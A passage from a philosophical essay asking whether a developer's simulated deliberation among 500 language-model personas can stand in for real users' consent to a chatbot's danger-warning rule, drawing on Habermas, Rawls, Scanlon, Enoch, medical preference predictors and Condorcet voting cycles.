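If one language model writes every part, though, the discussion resembles a novel with 500 characters. A novelist can be surprised by what her characters say, and may learn from making them argue, but everything they say comes from her, so they share her blind spots. If the model misses the possibility that someone might want a place where nobody is assessing them, none of the 500 will bring it up, and the modeled participants will appear to have no objections left. This is an epistemic problem, and experiments can test whether staged debate gives more accurate results than asking a model to reason alone.

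The developer could reduce the problem by running 500 separate systems, each trained on one person's letters and diaries. It would be odd to call that monological, since no single reasoner would be imagining everyone else. But the real people would still be absent. The number of systems affects how likely the developer is to miss something, but however many there are, Mina still hasn't given her answer.

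Habermas's rules for argument bring out another difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants must assert only what they genuinely believe, and must justify an assertion when someone asks or explain why they will not. If another participant asks the modeled Mina why she accepts the rule, the system will write a plausible reason, but the real Mina has asserted nothing and has nothing to justify. (The Habermas Machine, despite its name, does not stand in for anyone in this way.)

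### Rawls's reply

Habermas made a similar complaint about Rawls, whom he debated in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1995. His first criticism, according to *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* (Kędziora, 2019), concerns the design of the original position. The choosers do not know who they are, so they all reason alike, and a philosopher working alone can figure out what they would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas objected to theorists who design a society's basic norms "on the drafting table" because that takes the job of criticism away from citizens.

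Rawls denied that the original position was monological in any damaging way. He saw it as a device for thinking, and held that real citizens judge whether it is a good device and whether to accept the principles it produces. They do so over time, individually and in groups, and a philosopher has no more authority in the matter than anyone else. Rawls called this discussion among all citizens an "omnilogue". Gledhill (2010), in *Political Theory and Social Practices*, similarly argues that Rawls does not impose a moral blueprint on democratic citizens from outside, though Gledhill ultimately prefers Habermas's method.

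This seems a good defence of Rawls, and the developer could use it too by publishing the whole simulation and inviting people to examine it. But then any authority would come from real people's judgment of the simulation, and the 500 modeled acceptances would add none.

The simulation would also be harder to examine than the original position. A reader of Rawls can check at each step of his reasoning whether someone who did not know her place in society would choose as he says. Someone reading the simulation's transcript can assess the arguments in it but cannot work out from them why the model produced 410 acceptances in the earlier rounds instead of 230.

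### Ideal discussions and real ones

A defender of modeled agreements might object that Habermas compares simulations with something that never happens. No real discussion has included everyone affected, continued for as long as anyone had something to add, and been free of all pressure. Habermas concedes that discourse has "idealized, partly counterfactual presuppositions", though he thinks people who argue seriously do make them. So every real assembly only approximates the ideal, and a model might come closer. It can include more people than could meet in one place, and it can stop confident speakers from keeping shy ones from being heard.

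This objection is strong on the epistemic reading. If the aim is to find out what an ideal discussion would conclude, software is preferable to people whenever it approximates that discussion better. Habermas could still doubt that any current model does, but he would then be questioning only how well current models perform.

The objection is also a problem for the constitutive reading. If a norm's validity depends on an agreement that everyone would reach under ideal conditions, then no actual agreement is enough to make it valid. Habermas can plausibly claim at most that a real discussion gives the participants a provisional right to treat the norm as valid. They may hold one another to it until somebody raises an objection that they cannot answer.

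This claim is weaker than "participation makes norms valid", but a simulation still does not satisfy it. The participants may hold one another to the norm because each has accepted it for reasons the others know, but Mina has not accepted it. The remedy for leaving someone out of a real discussion is to let her in. If the developer instead responds to Mina's complaint by rerunning the model with a better version of her, she can make the same complaint again.

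### Speaking for people who are absent

Habermas does not require everyone affected by a moral norm to take part in discussing it. Infants and people not yet born cannot argue, and nobody could gather everyone else. So he lets participants speak for absent people by imagining their points of view, which he calls *advocatory* discourse. He also leaves some room for solitary thought. He writes that his idea of discourse places a heavier burden of justification on "the isolated judging subject" than a monological test would, which implies that a person judging alone can still try to meet it.

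The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to this view. If advocates may speak for others, two people could, in the extreme case, conduct the discourse on behalf of everyone alive and everyone yet to be born. It is hard to see why two people imagining all those others would produce better knowledge than one person doing so, and the difference between dialogue and monologue almost disappears.

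The objection refutes the claim that real discussion always gives better knowledge. It is weaker against the constitutive reading, because the two people have at least convinced each other and can hold each other to the result. But they have not accepted or rejected it on anyone else's behalf.

Habermas himself described something close to a modeled agreement in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), long before language models existed. He suggested that social theorists might act as advocates for groups whose shared interests society suppresses, by simulating the discourse that the groups were not having. He added that a simulated discourse could have only a hypothetical result, which would need testing against evidence about the groups.

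The developer could reasonably use a model as an advocate of this kind. Before the assistant has sent any warnings, nobody knows which people it might protect, so they cannot speak for themselves as a group. The developer also could not talk with every user. The model might supply what someone in danger would want to say, and real people could then answer it. But advocacy makes up for unavoidable absence. Mina is an adult with an account and an email address, and she is absent because the developer decided not to ask her.

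### How far the requirement depends on the theory

Someone could accept this account of Habermas and still reject his principles. He originally meant to derive (U) from the rules of argument and an idea of what it means to justify a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none of his critics and almost none of his followers think the derivation works. He gradually retreated to the more modest claim that (U) is part of the best reconstruction of the moral point of view. Rawls also considered Habermas's theory a *comprehensive* doctrine, one that takes sides on philosophical questions about which reasonable citizens disagree. If Rawls is right, the developer can fairly ask why its users should have to accept the theory before settling on a rule for a chatbot.

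The demand that people take part may need less theory than Habermas gives it. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued early on that (U) was redundant and that (D) should rest openly on moral premises she called universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. On her view, the developer should hear Mina because it owes her respect as an equal, whether or not the rules of argument commit anyone to doing so. The developer could answer that it respected her by carefully modeling what she thinks.

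## Whether a modeled agreement can respect the people it models

The developer could have written its warning rule in an afternoon, but it tried to work out what Mina and 499 other people would say about the rule. It can fairly ask how that could be disrespectful. It can draw an argument from two American philosophers, Charles Larmore and T. M. Scanlon, who both connect respect with what a person has reason to accept, whether or not she has actually accepted it.

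### Owing each person a justification

Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, objects to relying on force alone, though he denies that force is wrong in itself, since no state can do without it. Someone who obeys a rule only because she fears punishment still acts for a reason, but the people threatening her use her ability to reason merely to make her obey. They think they have good reasons for the rule but do not care whether she has any. Larmore concludes that respect requires coercive principles to be "as justifiable to that person as they presumably are to us".

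He applies this only to rules that people may enforce. The warning rule is a borderline case, since the developer cannot imprison Mina and she can stop using the assistant. But a warning could bring the police to her door, and she would take little comfort in the company having used no force itself.

Larmore also thinks that respect binds citizens whether or not they have agreed to it, because respect is their reason for seeking agreement. He again bases liberal politics on this idea in a later essay, *Respect for Persons* (Larmore, 2005). If he is right, the developer would still owe Mina a justification even if all 500 modeled participants voted that companies need not justify their rules to anyone.

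Scanlon extends the idea from coercion to moral wrongs in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he counts an act as wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". To apply the test, one compares a person's objection to a principle with other individuals' objections to the alternatives. Under the warning rule, a stranger might read an angry remark that Mina did not mean. Without it, a woman might not find out that her former partner has described a plan to hurt her. If the woman's burden is heavier, Mina cannot reasonably reject the rule because of hers. Each person's objection is compared separately, so the slight embarrassment of a million users would not outweigh the danger to the woman.

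The developer can make the strong reply that it considered the rule from each person's position and kept only what each could accept, which treats each of them as someone to whom it owes a justification. A real vote does not guarantee that, because a majority can outvote Mina without giving her any reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even suggests that a person has, in a sense, authorized the principles she could not reasonably reject.

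The developer was predicting people's answers, but Scanlon's test is about reasons. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets calling his view "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it rests on facts about what reasons people have to accept or reject principles. People's answers can be a poor guide to those facts. For instance, a self-sacrificing person may accept a principle that is very bad for her and that she could reasonably reject.

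Gerald Gaus, another philosopher in this tradition, has a version of the idea that suits a realistic model better. As Scanlon describes it, Gaus requires every citizen to have sufficient reason, by that citizen's own standards, to prefer a principle to having none on the matter. A model built from surveys might show what those standards are. But this requirement lets one person block a rule because he does not care about the people it protects. Suppose one of the 90 who voted against the warning rule thinks that women whose former partners threaten them have only themselves to blame. His refusal could block the rule, provided that others can make sense of his standards. Gaus thinks respect for the man requires this. Scanlon asks about respect for people who need help and do not get it because somebody considers them unworthy.

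If Scanlon is right, a perfect prediction of this man's vote does not help show whether the rule is justified. The model would be more useful for finding objections that the developer's staff had missed, such as Mina's wish for one place where nobody is assessing her. The staff would still have to judge how much weight each objection deserves, and they could not do that just by counting the modeled participants who raised it.

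### Deep commitments

Even if the developer gets everyone's reasons right, Mina may still have a complaint. Enoch explains why by separating two things people care about when they want to be asked for their consent. He begins with three unconscious patients, each of whom needs a blood transfusion to survive. The first would accept it if she were awake. The second is a Christian Scientist who would refuse because of her religion. The third would also refuse, but only because he is afraid of needles.

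Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the first and third patients. He is unsure about the Christian Scientist, but he is sure that treating her is more of a problem than treating the man who fears needles.

The difference between the man and the woman is surprisingly hard to explain. Both would refuse if they were awake, and one can stipulate that both would accept if they were rational. Whether they would be glad afterwards doesn't seem to explain it either. Her religion might forbid having a transfusion without regarding it as bad to have had one, so she too could wake up glad, and Enoch thinks the difference would remain.

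Enoch explains that her refusal reflects a deeper commitment. The man may want to be rid of his fear, or at least want his love of life to outweigh it. The woman identifies with her religion and wants it to guide what she does. Enoch borrows Harry Frankfurt's idea of a *higher-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. The woman's higher-order desires support her refusal, while the man's may oppose his. Giving her the transfusion would therefore be an "assault on her self", even though she is unconscious. Enoch calls the value at stake *nonalienation*, meaning that a person's life follows her own deep commitments.

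A developer that wants to serve this value needs more than a correct prediction of how people would vote. A model of the two patients could correctly predict "no" for both but miss the difference between them. Mina's objection to the warning rule might likewise come from something she cares about deeply or from an alarming article she read that morning.

Enoch also considers a Christian Scientist who is as committed as the first but would give in to his fear of dying and ask for the transfusion if he were awake. What he would say conflicts with his deep commitment. Enoch says he does not know what the doctor should do, but he suspects that both matter. A developer whose data showed a similar conflict would have to decide whether to model what users would say or what they are deeply committed to. It could easily make that choice in the model's instructions without noticing.

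Some deep commitments also deserve less deference than others. Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting to the few options they have, are less autonomous when injustice has shaped them. For example, a woman whose employers have always searched her bag and read her messages may no longer mind. An accurate model of her would accept almost any rule about confidences. She might accept the same rule in a real vote, so this problem is not unique to models. But in a real discussion, another participant could ask her why she expects so little, and she might begin to question her expectations.

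### The last say

Enoch's daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists, since it is his body and his life. If she still refuses, Enoch says, she offends against his autonomy. She denies him *sovereignty*, the last say over something that is his to decide, but she does not threaten his deep commitments, since he has none about salt.

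To find out whether hypothetical consent can ever replace actual consent, Enoch asks why people want actual consent. A thirsty person wants water to quench her thirst, and the water there would have been if it had rained cannot do that. Hypothetical consent, however, can serve its purpose if people want consent for the sake of nonalienation. A doctor can find out what an unconscious patient would accept under conditions that bring out her deep commitments, and then treat her in accordance with those commitments, although she has decided nothing.

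With sovereignty, hypothetical consent is as useless as hypothetical water. The father wants the decision to be his. If he has asked for the salt, it is beside the point that he would have gone without it if he had slept better or read more about blood pressure. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but cannot serve sovereignty. (This assumes that his reply to the Transitivity Argument succeeds.)

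The line between respecting a person's sovereignty and respecting only her commitments is not perfectly sharp. An editor who corrects an apparent wrong note in a composer's score may be respecting her sovereignty as well as her commitments, because the correction produces what she was trying to write. But if she insists that the note is right, he cannot claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it, even if he believes he is being loyal to her music.

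Mina is in the same position as the composer who is present. Suppose the model is right about her and the warning rule fits her deepest commitments, perhaps because she cares more about protecting people from violence than about anything else. Then the developer has avoided alienating her. But Enoch points out that a policy can fit a person's deep commitments and still infringe her sovereignty if others enforce it without her actual consent.

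Moving from the dinner table to public rules takes some care. When discussing the patients, Enoch warns that he is "not doing politics here", because people may not want a state that diagnoses which of its citizens' commitments are deep. Later in the article, he argues that a dictatorship could govern entirely in line with its subjects' commitments and still be a dictatorship.

A company's rule falls between the cases of the father's salt and the state. Mina cannot claim the last say over the warning rule the way the father can over his salt, because the people the assistant might warn also have a stake in it. She might claim a share in the decision, but a prediction does not give her that either.

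### What taking part adds

Japa Pallikkathayil, a philosopher whose unpublished work Enoch cites, imagines a colleague who is out of the office. The colleague would gladly lend one of her books if asked. She would still resent someone taking it without asking, and pointing out that she would have said yes does not answer her complaint.

Part of what she misses is being addressed. Stephen Darwall gives the best-known account of why this matters in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. He has a reason to move because she is in pain, and anyone who could move him would have a similar reason. If she tells him to get off, she gives him a further reason, which depends on her standing to make demands of him, and he has to answer to her if he stays. In his review essay *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall finds something similar in Scanlon's treatment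 of welfare. A person's welfare matters there because he could reasonably reject an argument that gave it no weight, so its importance depends on someone being able to object.

In a passage that Scanlon quotes, Rawls writes that, as a matter of mutual respect, reasons "are to be addressed to those concerned" when the occasion calls for it. The developer has addressed its reasons to a modeled participant instead. If the modeled Mina asks a hard question, the language model writes an answer, and nobody at the company has to give one. The developer could show users real respect by publishing its reasons and replying to those who write in, and it wouldn't need the simulation to do so.

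Taking part can also give people an equal say. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests and points of view, often without noticing. So a citizen who has to trust others to judge what is good for her cannot see that they are treating her as an equal, but she can see that she has the same vote as everyone else. Niko Kolodny's two-part "Rule Over None" (2014) connects an equal say with social equality, arguing that if some people have more power over decisions that bind everybody, the others are to that extent their inferiors.

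The modeled participants have equal votes, but the people they model have no say, because having a say means having some influence over the result. If all 500 real counterparts changed their minds, the result would still be 410 to 90. A single voter in an election rarely changes the outcome, but the voters control it together, each with an equal share. In the simulation, the developer has all the control because it chose the question, the profiles and the instructions.

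The developer might update the profiles every night from what its users write, so that if users changed their minds, the result would eventually change. Users would then have some influence, though most would not know when they were using it. The developer could also stop updating the profiles when it disliked the results.

Finally, people who take part can refuse for no good reason. Someone may decline to lend her bicycle because she is in a bad mood. Scanlon's test sensibly excludes such refusals because it is meant to determine whether principles are fair. But the father does not have to justify wanting salt before he gets it. Mina probably has no right to block a warning on a whim when somebody else is in danger, but in a real vote on the rule, her vote would count even if she cast it on a whim. Even if a very good model predicted that whim, Mina would not have had the chance to act on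 it.

### Automating the parts that matter for their own sake

If an equal say has value apart from its results, better predictions cannot replace it. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali make a similar argument about democracy in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), which examines proposals to have language models summarize public comments, combine opinions, and even represent voters by predicting what they would prefer on questions they have not seen. Lazar and Manuali conclude that, while power and resources are unequal and people disagree deeply about morality and politics, nobody should use language models to automate the parts of democracy that are valuable for their own sake. They also oppose letting models replace fair and transparent procedures for settling conflicts between people's interests and values.

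People count ballots, for example, only to get the total, so nothing of value is lost if a machine does it, provided the machine is accurate and others can check it. If a machine also filled in the ballots, even with exactly the choices the voters would have made, the total would be the same but the voters would not have decided anything.

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold governments to account. Using a model to help Mina understand the warning rule and write a complaint about it would be an example.

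Their argument will not persuade someone who values democracy only for the quality of its decisions. On that view, an accurate simulation that made better decisions than an election would be an improvement, and so might rule by a wise monarch. Larmore defines agreement by what reasonable citizens would accept, but he also says that no outside agency, such as an enlightened monarch, may impose basic political principles on them. His account of respect therefore gives the developer less support than it first seemed to.

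Elected politicians may seem to be a counterexample, because they also decide things for people whom they have not asked, and Lazar and Manuali compare AI proxies with them. But voters choose their politicians, can question them in public, and can remove them at the next election. Mina did not choose her modeled participant, and she has no way to dismiss it. (If she had authorized a model to speak for her and could withdraw her permission, she might keep her sovereignty.)

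### When nobody would have asked anyway

The developer has a good answer to some of this. It runs no elections, so its simulation does not replace a vote. Without the simulation, a few employees would have written the rule without considering most users' views. No company is going to ask its users about each of the small questions in Leike's proposal. Modeling users may not give them a say, but it seems more respectful than ignoring them.

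Enoch's examples of patients support this answer. He thinks that once a patient is unconscious, sovereignty no longer matters in the same way, but the doctor should still consider nonalienation. A doctor who tries to find out what the Christian Scientist believes respects her more than one who doesn't try. Proposals for software that predicts what incapacitated patients would choose rest on the same idea.

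The answer relies on comparing modeling people with ignoring them. If a host can't reach his dinner guest, he is right to remember that she is a vegetarian and plan the meal accordingly. But if she is in the next room and has said she would like to choose, he can't justify choosing for her by saying that another host would have served her beef.

So the answer works best when asking is not a real option and somebody has to decide anyway. It also needs a model that is right about what people care about, and low stakes help. Enoch mentions the philosopher Tom Dougherty's suggestion that it is fine to touch a sleeping passenger gently to wake her at the last stop, because she would plausibly have consented. Many of a chatbot's small choices are like this, such as whether to add a gentle warning to a recipe that uses raw eggs. If a model of the users is a better guide than three engineers' guesses,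 the developer should probably use it.

The warning rule is different because it is a single rule with serious consequences and the developer could ask people about it. It could announce the rule in advance and invite objections, or pay a few hundred randomly chosen users to discuss it. Drawing them by lottery from all users would give Mina the same chance of taking part as everyone else, which is at least a small share in the decision. She gets no comparable share when the developer picks her old survey answers for a profile.

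Applying Scanlon's test to the practice of modeling people, instead of to the warning rule, can help to decide when modeling is acceptable. One principle to test would let companies use a model's answer whenever they would otherwise have to ask people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can object to how a principle imposes a burden as well as to the burden's size. Its example is a lawn that will survive if only one person in ten walks on it. Those who have to keep off could reasonably reject a principle that gave the privilege to members of one race, even if they would lose no more than under a random draw.

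Mina might similarly accept the warning rule but reject the principle that lets a company answer for her. How reasonable that is depends on how asking her instead would affect other people. If asking is impossible, or would delay a decision that someone's safety depends on, other people's objection to waiting may outweigh hers. Her objection looks stronger if asking would take the developer some staff time and delay it by a month, and nobody would be harmed in the meantime.

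Modeling people can also be worse than ignoring them. A developer that can simulate an assembly overnight may cancel the real one it had planned. Once it announces that citizens support the rule after deliberation, Mina has to explain why she disagrees with a public that nobody consulted. If three employees had written the rule, they would have had to defend it themselves. The developer would treat Mina better by telling her that it used a model to look for objections its staff had missed and then made the decision itself. She would then know whom to argue with.

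## Whether there is a fact about what people would endorse

The developer claims that its users would endorse the warning rule. That could mean any of four things, and Mina might answer differently in each case.

| What "she would endorse it" could mean | Mina's answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Her modeled participant accepts the rule | Yes | In the old survey she said that she trusted technology companies |
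| She would accept it if someone asked her today | No, unless a trained person reads the conversation before anyone sends a warning | She does not trust software to judge what counts as danger |
| She would accept it after a real discussion | No, even with a trained reader | Another user's question has made her realize that she wants one place where nobody is assessing her |
| She would accept it after an ideal discussion | Perhaps yes, to a narrower rule | With unlimited time and everyone affected taking part, she has learned how often warnings save people and how often they are mistaken |

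The developer can read the modeled participant's answer in the transcript, and can email Mina to find out what she would say today. To learn what she would say after a real discussion, the developer would have to hold one, and her answer may depend on who else takes part. Nobody has ever held an ideal discussion, so nobody can check what she would say after one.

A defender of the simulation has to choose one of these meanings, because evidence for one may not support the others. The developer announced that citizens support the rule *after deliberation*, so it seems to mean what they would say after a real discussion. If it only meant what users would say today, it would have had no reason to model a discussion. An ideal discussion sounds more impressive, but the more ideal the conditions, the less the answer depends on Mina herself. A developer could easily test a model on what people say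 today and then advertise the result as what they would say under ideal conditions.

An experiment on voting suggests how much the choice can matter. Political theorists call a representative a *delegate* if she votes as her constituents would, and a *trustee* if she votes for whatever she judges to be best for them. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles for 100 invented American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare after a "yes" and after a "no" in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then combined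 the scores:

U(yes) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

They did the same for "no", and the higher total decided the vote. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the distant future more weight. In a simpler version, the models gave one short-term and one long-term score. The researchers also asked each model for its own vote, without giving it a biography.

On policies that divide experts, trustees that weighted the long term heavily voted more like the model's own default. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for an average of 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63% to 83%. Averaged over four models, support for more immigration was 59% among delegates and 92% among trustees. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income voters.

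On questions where experts largely agree, the trustees moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults agreed with the experts on these questions too, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the trustees were better informed or had just fallen back on those defaults. Since the voters were invented, we also cannot tell which role comes closer to what anybody would endorse. A company could still describe either the 59% or the 92% as what people would endorse, and few readers would ask which role the model had played.

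### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

People accept predictions of this kind most readily in medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, depriving her brain of oxygen. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

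When a patient can't decide for herself, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. In many countries, the surrogate should use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two elements of this standard, the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide if she were able to and the moral claim that people ought to act on the answer.

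Surrogates often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, pooled 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them.

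Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler then tried replacing the surrogate with a crude rule in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They assumed that every patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and that otherwise no patient wants it. They based this on surveys of Americans in general. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%, even though the rule took no account of who the patient was. Both figures are higher than the earlier 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

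Annette Rid and Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) explains that researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, and use a statistical model to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. Rid and Wendler suggested three roles for the estimate. Doctors and relatives could discuss it, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it went against the patient's values.

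Critics complained that S might be nothing like other women of her age. Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalized version, a language model further trained on the patient's emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. For instance, most young women like S might refuse tube feeding in her condition, while her own writing shows she would probably want it. The model would also estimate how sure she was, and how she would want other people to make the decision.

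*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first working test of a machine-learning predictor, though not of a personal language model. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The team built one model on demographic data, one on data that a hospital would probably have, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who worked on this predictor, had earlier criticized the personalized proposal. The proposal's defenders have yet to finish a detailed prototype, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

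The Swiss result concerns what people say in a survey. Someone might answer differently after talking it over with her doctor. On a BMJ blog, the developers of another resuscitation tool describe having trouble deciding whether to predict the instruction in the patient's file, the one she would have wanted there, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on after discussing it.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

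Some critics think that even a correct prediction can fail to respect a patient, because a machine cannot appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands such appreciation from relatives. Suppose a daughter knows from a recent conversation that her father does not want a ventilator, but not why. If she reports his wish, few people would think she had failed to respect him.

The point about reasons is fair, but the daughter is passing on something her father told her, while a predictor would have to work out something he never said. The later article has a better example, in which a model predicts that a man called John would not want doctors to keep him alive if he could no longer communicate. It cites a 1990 email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. His family can then judge how much the email matters, although they can't be certain that it influenced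 the prediction.

Patients may also care how other people find out what they want. Jakob Mainz raised this objection against the original predictor, and someone might also object to software going through her social media posts to decide whether she lives. Earp and colleagues answer that people should be able to refuse the predictor in advance or choose what goes into it. They also cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning how often surrogates are wrong. Most of those patients, though not all, apparently cared more about getting the right treatment than about who chose it.

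Funer and Hempeler put most weight on a different objection, which draws on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's book *Deciding for Others* (1990). Buchanan and Brock argue that a patient who writes an advance directive, a document saying how she wants doctors to treat her later, has already made a choice. They call a competent patient's choice "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference", and they argue that people misunderstand directives when they treat them as just very good evidence of what the patient would choose.

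This explains why the usual guidance puts the patient's own instructions first, then what she would presumably have wanted, and then, if nobody can tell, what would be best for her. Defenders of the predictors accept this order. They offer a prediction for cases where the patient has made no decision, and would set it aside if somebody found her signed instructions.

### An answer that nobody can check

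Nobody can ask S whether a prediction about her is right. If the doctors stop feeding her, she will die. Even a patient who recovers may have been changed so much by the illness that she answers differently than she would have before. Earp and colleagues accept in their 2026 article that no method, human or artificial, can overcome this problem.

Still, something can be true even if nobody will ever know it. A letter that burned before anyone read it had definite contents. An untossed coin would have landed heads or tails, but it seems wrong to say there is a hidden fact about which. A patient's unspoken wishes might be definite but unknown, like the letter's contents, or there might be no fact about them, as with the coin.

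Some evidence suggests that many are at least partly like the coin. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, argues that people's preferences about future treatment are only 60% to 80% reliable, and that this limits how far anyone could validate a predictor. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

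Inconsistent answers limit how accurate a prediction can be. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. If a researcher asks her twice, her two answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A predictor that always named her usual answer would be wrong 20% of the time, and no amount of extra data could improve on that. Some of the surrogates' mistakes may therefore be due to patients who would have answered differently a month later.

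How much this matters depends on the patient. The Christian Scientist in Enoch's example would refuse a transfusion whenever asked. S was 26 and may never have thought about tube feeding.

Doctors have to accept this uncertainty because S cannot answer and they cannot avoid deciding, since continuing to feed her is also a decision. They can base a prediction on her life before her heart stopped, including her religion or lack of one, what she feared most, and her experience of watching relatives grow old. The choice is also mainly about her own life.

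Most of this is missing in Mina's case. The developer has time to ask her, and the rule affects many other people. There remains the idea that she already has commitments a model could pick up, but a discussion makes even that less certain.

### Views that form during a discussion

Mina would have accepted a trained reader until the man whose sister was attacked asked her about one. Perhaps she had always wanted a place where nobody was assessing her, and his question only brought this out. In that case, a good enough model might have found this wish in her letters and diaries, much as a predictor might find S's fears in her emails.

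But imagine that the man stays home that evening and a woman speaks instead. She describes how a neighbour overheard a threat and called the police in time. Mina remembers a friend who was less lucky, and decides she would want somebody to read her messages if it might save a person like that. She is as sincere as in the other discussion, and both times she feels she has worked out what she really thinks. If both evenings were equally likely, it is hard to see which view was hers beforehand. Her concerns could have developed in either direction, and what other people said made the difference.

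Patients also form views in conversation. Funer and Hempeler recommend advance care planning, in which a patient and staff discuss her values to work out what she wants. This would be less useful if patients always knew what they wanted beforehand. So even in the medical case, S may have had no settled wish about tube feeding for anyone to predict.

A group discussion can go many more ways. What Mina says after the man's question affects what the next person says, which affects what Mina hears next. If ten people speak in turn and each could plausibly make either of two points, there are 1,024 possible discussions (2¹⁰). Many of them will reach the same conclusion, especially if the question is easy. On a hard question, though, even a model with complete information about every participant at seven o'clock could have no single answer to predict for ten o'clock.

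### Three people and three rules

A group can lack a single answer even when every member's view is settled and everybody knows what it is. Suppose three users are choosing among these rules:

- A: the software sends warnings by itself.
- B: a trained person reads the conversation and decides whether to send a warning.
- C: nobody sends warnings.

The man whose sister was attacked wants fast warnings, would put up with a human reader, and thinks no warnings would be worst. Before he asks his question, Mina wants a human reader and would rather have no warnings than leave them to software. A nurse would prefer no warnings, but if there have to be some, she would rather software read her messages than a stranger.

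| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | A | B | C |
| Mina | B | C | A |
| The nurse | C | A | B |

If they vote on two rules at a time, A beats B, because the man and the nurse both prefer it. B beats C, because the man and Mina prefer it. But C beats A, because Mina and the nurse both prefer having no warnings to leaving them to software. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles like this in 1785.

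The result now depends on who arranges the votes:

- If they vote on A against B and then put the winner up against C, C wins.
- If they start with B against C, A wins.
- If they start with C against A, B wins.

The rule that enters the voting last wins. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second does not produce a winner either, because each rule gets three points. A developer with a perfect model of all three people could make any of the rules come out as "what they would agree to" by choosing the order of the votes, without misrepresenting what any of them wants.

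Talking might get them out of the cycle. If the man asks Mina his question and she comes to dislike a human reader as much as software, she will put C first, and C will beat both other options in any order. If Mina keeps her view but persuades the nurse that a trained stranger is better than a machine, the nurse's ranking becomes C-B-A, and B wins in any order. So the same three people could settle on C, settle on B, or remain in a cycle, depending on who says what to whom.

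Real assemblies also have this problem, and a chairman who understands it can exploit it. But the members are present and can object to the order he sets, ask for a different one, or agree on a rule for breaking cycles before they know whom it will favour. When a developer sets the order for modeled participants, the people being modeled are not there to object.

### What a range of outcomes can settle

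A defender can accept all of this and make a claim only about probabilities. An untossed coin has a definite chance of landing heads, even if there is no fact about how it would have landed. Similarly, there may be a fact about how likely a group is to end up with each rule. Suppose the developer runs the simulated discussion 1,000 times, varying the order of the speakers and of the votes, and B wins 450 times, A 310 and C 240. If the model is accurate, the developer has learned roughly how likely its users would be to choose each rule.

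This seems right, and for some questions it may be all the developer needs. Suppose the developer had added a fourth rule, under which the assistant reports worrying conversations to the user's employer, and that rule never won. That would be good evidence that almost no discussion among these users would lead to that rule. If one rule won 990 out of 1,000 runs, the different results in the other ten would matter little.

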